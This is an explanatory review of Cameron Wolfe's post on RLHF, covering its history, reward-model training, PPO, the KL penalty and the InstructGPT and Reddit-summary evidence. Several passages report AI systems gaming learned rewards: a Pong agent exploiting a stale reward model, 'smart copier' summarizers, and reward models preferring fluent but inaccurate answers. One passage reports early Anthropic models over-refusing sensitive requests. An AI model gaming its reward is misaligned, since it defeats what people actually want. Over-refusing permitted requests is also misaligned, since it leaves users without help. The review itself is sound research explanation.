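# Cameron R. Wolfe's "The Story of RLHF": what it explains and how its account holds up

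## The post, the problem it starts from and the origins it gives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to behave in ways people prefer. People compare two or more of the system's outputs and pick the best one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT and ChatGPT from language models that wrote fluently but did not reliably do what users asked. By 2023, RLHF was the central method for finetuning the strongest language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of its weaknesses.

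Cameron R. Wolfe's *The Story of RLHF* (2024) is a long explanation of the method from his newsletter, Deep (Learning) Focus, which had more than 51,000 subscribers by May 2026. Wolfe has a doctorate in deep learning and was Director of AI at Rebuy when he wrote it. He writes for people who already know roughly how reinforcement learning and language models work, and links to earlier posts for those who don't. He begins with what came before RLHF (supervised learning, the idea of alignment, older ways of scoring text), then explains the procedure, goes through two OpenAI papers in detail, briefly covers newer variants, and finishes with why he thinks the method works so well.

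### Three stages of training, and what "alignment" means here

The model is first pretrained to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model the same way on a much smaller set of example responses, usually written by people for the purpose, so that it learns to imitate them. In RLHF, which normally follows SFT, people judge responses instead of supplying examples.

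Researchers had finetuned models on labeled examples for years before chatbots. BERT, a 2018 model that could classify text but not generate it, was finetuned this way. Wolfe uses the name SFT only for the narrower case in which a generative model learns to imitate whole responses. He is slightly imprecise when he writes that RLHF, unlike the earlier stages, is not supervised learning. That is true of its last step, but the reward model learns from labeled comparisons through ordinary supervised learning.

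Wolfe uses "alignment" to mean teaching a language model to produce output that matches what people want. A developer draws up criteria for this, and Wolfe's examples are helpfulness (the model does what the user asked), safety (it avoids "unsafe" responses, a term he puts in quotation marks and doesn't define) and factuality (it doesn't make things up). These are all properties of a piece of text, so someone with enough time and knowledge could check them one response at a time.

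The word also has a wider sense, which appears in a passage Wolfe quotes. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* that they were motivated partly by "longer-term concerns" about AI systems not doing what people want. A summarizer that invents a fact makes a low-risk mistake that a reader can easily spot, but they expected more powerful systems with more important jobs to make subtler mistakes that affect safety. Wolfe presents this as foresight about what became of the method, which is fair. But the passage also raises a problem that his three criteria don't address. If people can't see a mistake, their preferences won't count against it, so a method that relies on those preferences can't correct it.

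### Likely text and good text

The central argument of the post is that SFT optimizes the wrong thing. Take a prompt $x$ and a human-written response $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. SFT adjusts the model $\pi$ to make this quantity small:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In words, the model should give high probability to each token that the person actually wrote. What a developer wants is for the model's own responses to be good. If $q(x,y)$ stands for how good people would judge a response to be, the goal is to make

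$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[q(x,y)\right]$$

large. The first formula has no $q$ in it, and the only text it ever looks at is the human's.

For example, suppose the human-written summary of a news story is "The council approved the new budget". When the model reaches the third word, its SFT loss depends only on how much probability it gives to "approved". If it gives 40%, the loss is the same whether most of the other 60% went to "passed", which would be fine, or to "rejected", which would be false. People who read the model's summaries would care a great deal about the difference. SFT also treats sloppy and excellent examples alike, so a model that fits its data perfectly will reproduce the sloppiness. Wolfe makes this second point himself when he says that the model only learns to produce output comparable to its training set.

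This argument shows that the objectives differ, but not that SFT gives bad results. The two objectives would mostly agree if the examples were uniformly excellent and the model fit them closely, and experiments are needed to measure the gap between them. Wolfe grants that SFT works well in some domains and that open-source developers were using it widely when he wrote.

Wolfe says several times that RLHF trains the model "directly" on human feedback, but no person judges the model's outputs during the reinforcement learning step. That step trains the model to increase the reward model's estimate of $q$, which can be wrong. Wolfe says in a footnote that the final quality depends heavily on the reward model's accuracy. This point probably belonged in the main text, because it means RLHF replaces one stand-in for human judgment with another, in the hope that the new one is much closer.

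### The same complaint about ROUGE

Wolfe finds the same kind of mismatch in how researchers used to grade generated text. They usually scored summaries with ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which compares an output with a human-written reference. In its simplest form, it counts how many of the reference's words appear in the output.

In the council example, the reference, "The council approved the new budget", has six words. The output "The council rejected the new budget" matches five of them and scores 0.83, though it says the opposite. "Councillors passed next year's spending plan" is a decent paraphrase but matches none, so it scores zero. A stricter version of ROUGE counts pairs of neighboring words instead of single words, but the false sentence still matches three of the five pairs and the paraphrase still matches none.

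Wolfe writes that such scores work reasonably well for summarization and translation but break down on more open-ended tasks like dialogue. One of his own sources, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), reports worse results for summarization than his description suggests. It compares ROUGE with crowdworkers' quality ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles. The rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version of ROUGE, and about six in ten of the summaries classed as good by ROUGE were not good by the human ratings. Scores that compare meaning through embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) did only slightly better, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.33.

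Both descriptions can be right, because ROUGE's reliability depends on what is being compared. Averaged over many articles, it ranks summarization systems fairly reliably, as Böhm and colleagues acknowledge, but it is bad at telling a good summary of one article from a mediocre summary of the same article. Reinforcement learning depends on that second ability because it rewards each summary individually. The case against ROUGE as a training signal is therefore stronger than the post makes it, and it holds even for summarization, the task ROUGE was designed for.

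### The origins Wolfe gives

The section headed "Where did RLHF come from?" contains very little history and answers with the motivation just described. The history comes later, in a few lines. Wolfe says most AI researchers credit two papers with first applying RLHF to large language models: the one by Stiennon and colleagues, on summarization, and *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) by Long Ouyang and colleagues, which introduced InstructGPT. He adds that both draw heavily on two papers from 2019, the study by Böhm and colleagues and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI.

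Wolfe goes no further back than that. He does not name *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in the text or the bibliography, although researchers usually give it as the starting point of the modern method. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for instance, credits Christiano and colleagues with popularizing today's standard methodology.

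Even on its own terms, the "first applied" claim is a bit shaky. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had already trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on human preferences and called it a large language model. The smallest model that Stiennon and colleagues trained had 1.3 billion parameters, less than twice as many. Whether the first application came in 2019 or 2020 therefore depends on how many parameters a model needs to count as "large".

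### What the 2017 paper did

Christiano and colleagues, who were at OpenAI and DeepMind, did not use a language model in their work. Their problem was that reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores behavior, and nobody knows how to write one for many tasks. They give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but it is hard to demonstrate how a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape should move. A person could also score everything the robot does, but deep reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch all of it would be too expensive.

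So they trained a neural network, called the reward model, to predict the person's judgments and supply the learning algorithm's rewards. This was meant to reduce the amount of human labeling, and people had to label less than 1% of what the agent did.

In the experiments, a contractor saw two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened, called a tie, or clicked "can't tell". Answering took three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They treated the predicted rewards roughly like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other, and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The agent kept practicing while the answers came in and the reward model kept updating.

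On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one that had access to the real reward. On seven Atari games, training used 5,500 comparisons and the results were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm with access to the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each run with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The curves for human feedback show single runs, while the others average three or five, so small differences between them don't mean much.

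In the best example, which had no score to compare against, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time. It learned from 900 comparisons, which the authors made themselves in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues place their basic idea in a long line of earlier work on learning from ratings and rankings. They say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as 2012 and 2014 papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, which dealt with much smaller problems. Akrour's group had people compare whole runs. By using short clips instead, Christiano's group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. They claimed to have reduced the human effort enough to make the idea practical for deep learning.

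They also found a failure that matters later. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and never updated the reward model, it captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent optimized for that part in strange ways. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

### What the two 2019 papers added

Böhm and colleagues came to a learned reward through summarization, where researchers were already using reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward. They don't cite the 2017 paper. They replaced ROUGE with a model that takes in the article and a summary and predicts how people would rate the summary, with no reference summary needed. Wolfe correctly describes this as learning from ratings, but Böhm and colleagues got better results when they turned the ratings into pairs and trained the model to prefer the higher-rated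 summary than when they trained it to predict the rating itself. The best version's correlation with human judgment was about 0.5, which is far from perfect but much better than ROUGE's.

Their cleanest test of whether a better reward gives better summaries kept the summarization system the same and changed only the reward. On 20 articles, three readers gave an average rating of 2.20 out of 3 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE, even though the ROUGE-trained version had higher ROUGE scores. In a second test, on 30 articles, their system scored 2.52 and the best rival 2.27, but those systems differed in more than the reward. The samples are small, but they support the claim Wolfe's argument needs, that raising ROUGE scores is not the same as pleasing readers. However, neither test involved finetuning a large language model, and the reinforcement learning mostly decided which sentences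 to extract from the article.

Ziegler and colleagues combined these ideas. Their team included three of the 2017 authors (Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei), and they state explicitly that they follow the 2017 paper in asking people to choose among outputs. They describe the work of Böhm and colleagues as concurrent, so neither 2019 paper built on the other. Ziegler's team started from a pretrained language model, built the reward model from the same network, and trained with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that later papers kept. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model drifted too far from where it started, an idea they took from Natasha Jaques and colleagues.

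This worked with little data for simple matters of style. Labelers saw four continuations of a book passage and picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the finetuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

Summarization went wrong when the model, trained with 60,000 labels, became what the authors call a "smart copier". It copied 98% of its sentences whole from the source on news articles and 71% on Reddit posts. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written references 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source text, copied without a model, to the model's summaries.

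The researchers offer two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Labelers in a hurry may also have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. On Reddit summaries, the researchers picked the same option out of four as the labelers 46% of the time, and as each other about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, which suggests that the labelers' judgments matched the researchers' only loosely.

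This mismatch resembles the one at the start of Wolfe's post. SFT optimized for likely text when people wanted good text, and here the training optimized for what labelers clicked on when the researchers wanted something else. The post mentions the paper only as a source of technique and leaves out the smart copiers. That episode would have shown readers why researchers and annotators must stay in close agreement, as the post stresses.

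### Where others begin

Nathan Lambert's book-length introduction to the subject, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts the history earlier than Wolfe does. The history chapter in the Manning edition covers three eras: reinforcement learning on preferences up to 2018, human preferences on language models from 2019 to 2022, and the ChatGPT era since. Wolfe's account begins with the second. Lambert says he includes the older papers because they explain why the procedure looks as it does, although some of them had nothing to do with language models. He thanks Wolfe in the book's acknowledgments.

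*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, defines the field more by subject than by date. It treats language models as the most prominent application but also covers robotics and other control tasks, image generation and recommender systems. It places RLHF within reinforcement learning in general, with chatbots as one area where the method caught on. The *Open Problems* survey traces the method further back, to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose.

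Starting in 2019 is defensible for a newsletter about language models, because a reader can follow the path from Ziegler's paper to InstructGPT without knowing about the 2017 work on backflips. But that reader mostly misses the reasons behind the method. Wolfe presents RLHF as a fix for SFT, although the 2017 agents had no SFT stage. He treats the reward model as a standard component without explaining that it exists to reduce how much human feedback is needed. He makes the wider worry about misaligned AI seem to begin with Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, though Christiano and colleagues had already given it as a motive on the first page of their 2017 paper. He also leaves out the endless Pong rally, an early warning about relying too much on a learned reward.

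*The History and Risks of RL and HF* (2023) argues that assumptions inherited from earlier technologies can become blind spots in RLHF. One possible example is the 2017 setup's use of a single number to represent everything a person likes or dislikes about a clip. That was a reasonable simplification for a robot doing backflips, but reward models for chatbots kept it for responses that have to be helpful, safe and true at once.

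## The training procedure, step by step

Wolfe divides RLHF into three steps: collecting comparisons, training the reward model, and training the language model, called the policy, with reinforcement learning. A flaw in the comparisons becomes a flaw in the reward model, which the policy then learns to exploit.

### Collecting comparisons

This step needs prompts and a model that can already answer them, usually one that has been through SFT. It produces preference data, meaning records of which response to a prompt a person liked better.

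Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts as prompts for summarization. For each post, they gathered summaries from the current policy, its SFT starting point, other baseline models and the post's author. A labeler then picked the better of two summaries. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from people trying out OpenAI's models in its web interface, and had labelers rank four to nine responses at once. Ranking $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36.

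Wolfe rightly calls this efficient, but the 36 comparisons provide less information than 36 separate judgments would. If the labeler misreads one of the nine responses, all eight pairs that include it could be wrong.

Meta went back to showing two responses at a time for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open models. Wolfe says Meta did this to make the job easier and the comparisons more accurate, but the main reason Meta's researchers give in *Llama 2* (2023) is that using only two responses per prompt let them cover a wider range of prompts. Annotators wrote the prompts themselves and marked how much better the response they chose was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way.

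After the 2019 models mostly learned to copy sentences from the source text, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their labelers. They provided detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking agreement. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Even the people who define the task disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, so better onboarding probably can't remove all disagreement.

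*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a much more relaxed approach at Anthropic, which mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers chose workers for the quality of their writing, and later found that they and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Crowdworkers still clearly preferred the trained models to the untrained ones. That is evidence that the procedure works, but only by the standard of the people who supplied the labels, which may not be what the researchers wanted.

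This step went wrong in two ways in the same project. First, Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, because few workers checked them. Second, workers who were trying to provoke bad behavior had to choose the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but had few examples of handling a harmful request well. Many early models overreacted to anything sensitive as a result, such as by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

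### Training the reward model

A language model's output layer gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that computes a single score for the whole response, usually from the model's internal state at the last token. The new layer starts with random weights, while the rest of the network starts with the weights from its earlier training.

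Meta started its reward models from its chat models so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge than the policy might reward invented facts. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues matched the two models less closely, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing power and partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

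As in the 2017 work, the gap between two scores determines the chance that a person prefers one response to the other. If $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one, the model's predicted probability of the person's actual choice is

$$\sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

and the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that a person prefers the first, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 1.17. Training changes the network to reduce the loss, which raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the adjustment is stronger when the model has the order wrong. The labels record only which response was preferred, so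 the model learns the scores themselves during training.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. This also takes much less computation. For nine responses, the model scores nine texts instead of the 72 it would score if it handled the 36 pairs separately.

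#### Llama 2's margin

The standard loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. Meta used its annotators' strength ratings by subtracting a margin $m$ from the gap:

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

A margin of 1 raises the loss on the example pair from 0.37 to about 0.80. To bring it back to 0.37, the reward model would have to widen the gap from 0.8 to 1.8. Meta tried two sets of margins, one running from 0 for the weakest preferences to 1 for the strongest, and the other from 0 to 3.

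Wolfe rightly presents the margin as a simple way to use the extra information, but it didn't help much. *Llama 2* reports that the smaller margins raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, and the larger ones raised it to 62.9%. Most of the gain came on pairs with a clear winner. The margins also pushed scores towards the extremes, which could cause trouble later because PPO can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

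#### Why developers normalize the scores

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so training leaves the zero point arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted all the scores until the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' example responses. After that, a positive score means roughly "better than the average human-written example". (A footnote in Wolfe's post says that the average is over the training dataset, which isn't quite right.)

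Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which response is best, so this mainly makes the numbers easier to work with. Rescaling the scores changes their weight relative to the penalty that the next step subtracts. Doubling every score has the same effect on that trade-off as halving the penalty. Meta both shifted and rescaled its scores before reinforcement learning, partly to keep them in balance with the penalty.

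People only compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss also doesn't force a score of 1 on a poem to mean the same as a score of 1 on a tax question. Shifting all the scores by the same amount can't fix this.

A reward model can also strongly prefer the worse answer. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was fluent, detailed and subtly inaccurate. Their reward models strongly preferred the inaccurate one. The researchers point out that the models had trained only on machine-written responses, so this human-written pair was unlike their training data. That is a reasonable explanation for this result, but reinforcement learning also leads to text unlike the training data, because it keeps changing what the policy writes.

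### Reinforcement learning

The last step uses the SFT model, the reward model and a set of prompts, and needs no new human labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Meta ran this loop for 200 to 400 iterations with batches of 512, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 scored responses per run.

In Wolfe's description, each token is an action, and the state is the text so far. An episode ends when the policy produces its end-of-response token, and the reward model scores the response only then. With a single score, it is hard to tell which tokens were responsible for it. Suppose the policy summarizes the earlier news story about the council's budget as "The council rejected the new budget". The reward model gives the whole sentence a low score, although only one word is wrong.

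#### PPO in outline

PPO deals with this by training another network, the value function, to predict the final reward from each point in the response. Suppose it predicts 0.5 after "The council" and −0.7 after "The council rejected". The change of −1.2 is a rough estimate of the advantage of "rejected", meaning how much better or worse the token was than expected. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. In practice, it usually combines prediction errors over several tokens, because a single prediction is noisy.

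PPO also limits how far it moves at once. It generates a batch of responses, then often takes several training steps on that batch. For each token it computes the ratio $\rho$ between the token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the batch. With $A$ for the advantage, it maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where "clip" means that any ratio outside the range counts as the nearest end of it. Meta set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If "approved" had a 40% probability and a positive advantage, PPO gains nothing from raising it above 48% on that batch. If it had a negative advantage, PPO gains nothing from lowering it below 32%. Then the policy writes a new batch and the limits start again from its new probabilities.

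Wolfe says early researchers chose PPO for its "simplicity, robustness, and efficiency", but gives no details of how it works. In October 2025 his newsletter, *Deep (Learning) Focus*, ran a guide to PPO that describes it as a "complex RL algorithm". The later description seems closer to what a developer has to deal with, because a full setup has four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value function separate from the policy because early updates to the value function could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining if the two shared parameters.

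#### The KL penalty

PPO's limit applies to each batch, so many small steps in the same direction can still take the policy a long way. The KL penalty measures the total distance from the frozen SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when the policy is more likely than the SFT model to generate the response. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

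For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.2. One response scores 2.0 but has a log-ratio of 4, so the policy is about 55 times as likely to produce it as the SFT model was. Its net reward is $2.0 - 0.8 = 1.2$. Another response scores only 1.5 but has a log-ratio of 1, so its net reward is higher, at $1.5 - 0.2 = 1.3$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first response would have the higher net reward, 1.6 to 1.4. The developer's choice of $\beta$ therefore determines how much the reward model's score counts relative to staying close to the SFT model.

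Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on one narrow way of writing, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. Without the second effect, over-optimization is more likely, meaning the policy produces text that scores well but reads badly. "One reward at the end" is a simplification, because the penalty is usually applied at each token, as a small deduction or bonus.

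Developers disagree about how strong the KL penalty needs to be. Meta used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected they didn't need the penalty at all. Their policies typically had a KL divergence below 100, so the average penalty was less than 0.1. On their scale, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another has only about a 52% chance of being the one a person prefers. Meta's coefficients aren't directly comparable with theirs, because Meta's scores are on a different scale. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved towards training reasoning models on answers that a program can check, and that many developers have turned the penalties off.

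#### The pretraining term and the alignment tax

After reinforcement learning, OpenAI's models did worse than the original GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax", meaning that making a model behave as people want costs some of its other abilities. To reduce it, they kept training on ordinary pretraining text at the same time. The complete objective for InstructGPT was to maximize

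$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

The first part is the penalized reward from before. The second rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text $z$ well, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. The KL penalty applies to responses to users' prompts, while the pretraining term applies to the general text that the model first learned from. Adding the pretraining term greatly reduced the losses, and labelers liked the results about as much as before.

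Wolfe mentions the alignment tax only in connection with InstructGPT, which could give the impression that it always comes with RLHF. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their small models lost a lot of ability after RLHF, but their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with them. They got this result without a pretraining term. Their models, training data and tests differed from OpenAI's, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's term was unnecessary, but it does suggest that the tax depends on the model and the setup.

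### Repeated rounds

The reward model learns from an older policy's responses. As the policy improves, its responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from, so the scores become less reliable as they rise. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the method, gives this as the reason for repeating the procedure. Developers collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again, which works but is slow and expensive.

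Wolfe writes that RLHF is typically applied more than once, citing five rounds for Llama 2 and weekly updates at Anthropic. Both examples are correct, with some qualifications. Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons and trained five successive versions of its chat model. Until the fourth version, it used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt and then trains, as in SFT, on the one the reward model scores highest. After that, Meta also ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling produced.

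More rounds didn't improve everything. The third version of the chat model was worse than earlier ones at rhyming lines in poems. Meta had trained it only on samples from the version before it, and fixed the problem by adding back the best samples from all earlier versions. Comparisons also got harder as the models improved. Annotators more often saw two responses of nearly equal quality and marked their choice as "negligibly better" or "unsure".

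Anthropic's weekly updates lasted about five weeks, at the end of a project that had already collected most of its data. Each time, the researchers trained a new model instead of continuing to train the old one. To test whether the later comparisons helped, they trained two models with the same settings and equal amounts of data, one on comparisons from the start of the project only and the other on a mix that included later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence for repeated rounds, though Bai and colleagues warn that their crowdworkers probably got better over the project too.

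The two OpenAI papers at the center of Wolfe's post are weaker examples of repeating the steps. Ouyang and colleagues say that developers can repeat the last two steps continuously, but most of their comparisons came from SFT models and only some from models trained with PPO. Stiennon and colleagues changed their procedure as they went, so they didn't repeat exactly the same cycle.

### "Offline" and "online"

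Wolfe calls this approach "offline", following Stiennon and colleagues, who used the word because they sent labelers large batches of comparisons and retrained between batches. They called the 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues "online" because labels kept arriving while the policy trained. In this usage, the terms describe when the human labels arrive.

Most later writing uses "online" and "offline" to describe where the responses come from. PPO is online because the policy keeps writing new responses during training and learns from those. DPO, a simpler method that trains directly on preference data, is offline in its basic form because it learns from a fixed set of stored responses. *The Importance of Online Data* classifies the two methods this way, even though both start from the same fixed set of human preferences. Wolfe follows the same usage in a later post, *GRPO++*, where he calls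 RLHF an online algorithm. He hasn't changed his mind about how the method works. The standard procedure has an offline part, since the human labels arrive in batches, and an online part, since the policy trains on fresh responses.

Anthropic adds to the confusion by calling its weekly rounds "online", although Bai and colleagues admit that this use is unconventional. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a more precise term for such a schedule, "batch online". The developer can ask for new preference labels during training, but does so in large batches because updating the model is expensive.

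## The evidence and the three reasons given for the method's success

Wolfe's evidence that RLHF works comes mainly from two OpenAI experiments, one on summarizing Reddit posts and one on InstructGPT. He gives three reasons the method beats supervised learning: ranking answers is easier than writing them, people can recognize better answers than they could write, and reward models predict human judgments well.

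### Summarizing Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They filtered about three million posts down to 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two-thirds of these posts concerned relationships. They trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, first through SFT on these summaries and then through RLHF with about 65,000 comparisons.

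Labelers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for an SFT model ten times as large and about 70% for the larger RLHF model.

Wolfe notes that the researchers capped summaries at 48 tokens because length affects quality scores, but he doesn't mention that the RLHF models learned to write longer summaries within the cap, which labelers preferred. After a statistical adjustment for length, the larger model's preference rate fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

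Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the larger RLHF model a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the Reddit authors. Wolfe notes that the biggest gain was in coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes. A longer summary can include more of it, so this gain partly overlaps with the effect of length.

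The post also says that the models did well on news articles without further training. The ratings support this, but they also show that the test was a strange one:

| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article, copied | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, an older Google model, finetuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
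| 6.7B model, SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B model, RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, pretraining only | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model, SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

Models trained with RLHF on Reddit posts summarized news articles clearly better than models trained with SFT on Reddit posts. But simply copying the start of the article scored higher than any of the summaries, including the human-written ones. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases where labelers strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the human-written highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that wasn't in the article. A score close to that of the human summaries is therefore weaker evidence of a model's quality than it seems.

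A bigger problem is that the experiment lacks a fair supervised baseline. The SFT models imitated whatever Reddit users had written, while the RLHF models benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would spend similar labeler time on writing good summaries for SFT, and say they couldn't afford it. Their result shows that RLHF with careful labels beats imitation of mediocre examples, but not which method makes better use of labeler time. Wolfe doesn't raise this issue.

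### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and applied the method to general requests. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. More than half of the requests in the reward model's data were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

The most famous result is that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Wolfe compares this to the Reddit result, where a small RLHF model also beat a much larger supervised one. However, this GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so the comparison measures the combined effect of SFT and RLHF.

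Labelers preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score. Wolfe gives the 71% figure in a footnote but doesn't say which model got the examples.

The post's text omits the comparison that best isolates the effect of RLHF. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. The later stages of training produced this large gain, but they also used many extra human labels. As with the Reddit experiment, nobody knows how much the SFT model would have improved if labelers had spent that time writing more examples.

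More supervised data wouldn't have helped unless it was the right kind. Ouyang and colleagues also finetuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language tasks into instructions. The FLAN model beat the SFT model only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8%. The SFT model had learned from far fewer prompts, but they resembled customers' actual requests. Some of InstructGPT's success therefore comes from its choice of prompts, which it shares with the SFT model.

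Wolfe also writes that InstructGPT was more truthful and slightly less toxic than "pretrained and supervised models". It was more truthful than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarization, where it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But he is wrong that it was less toxic than the supervised (SFT) model, which was the least toxic of all, although labelers liked that model's outputs least in the toxicity test, perhaps because they were very short. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language, and it was much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic language.

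### Is ranking easier than writing?

Wolfe argues that people find it much easier to rank answers than to write them, so they label faster and more accurately. Ranking is probably easier for most tasks, but labelers didn't spend equal time on comparisons and written examples in either experiment.

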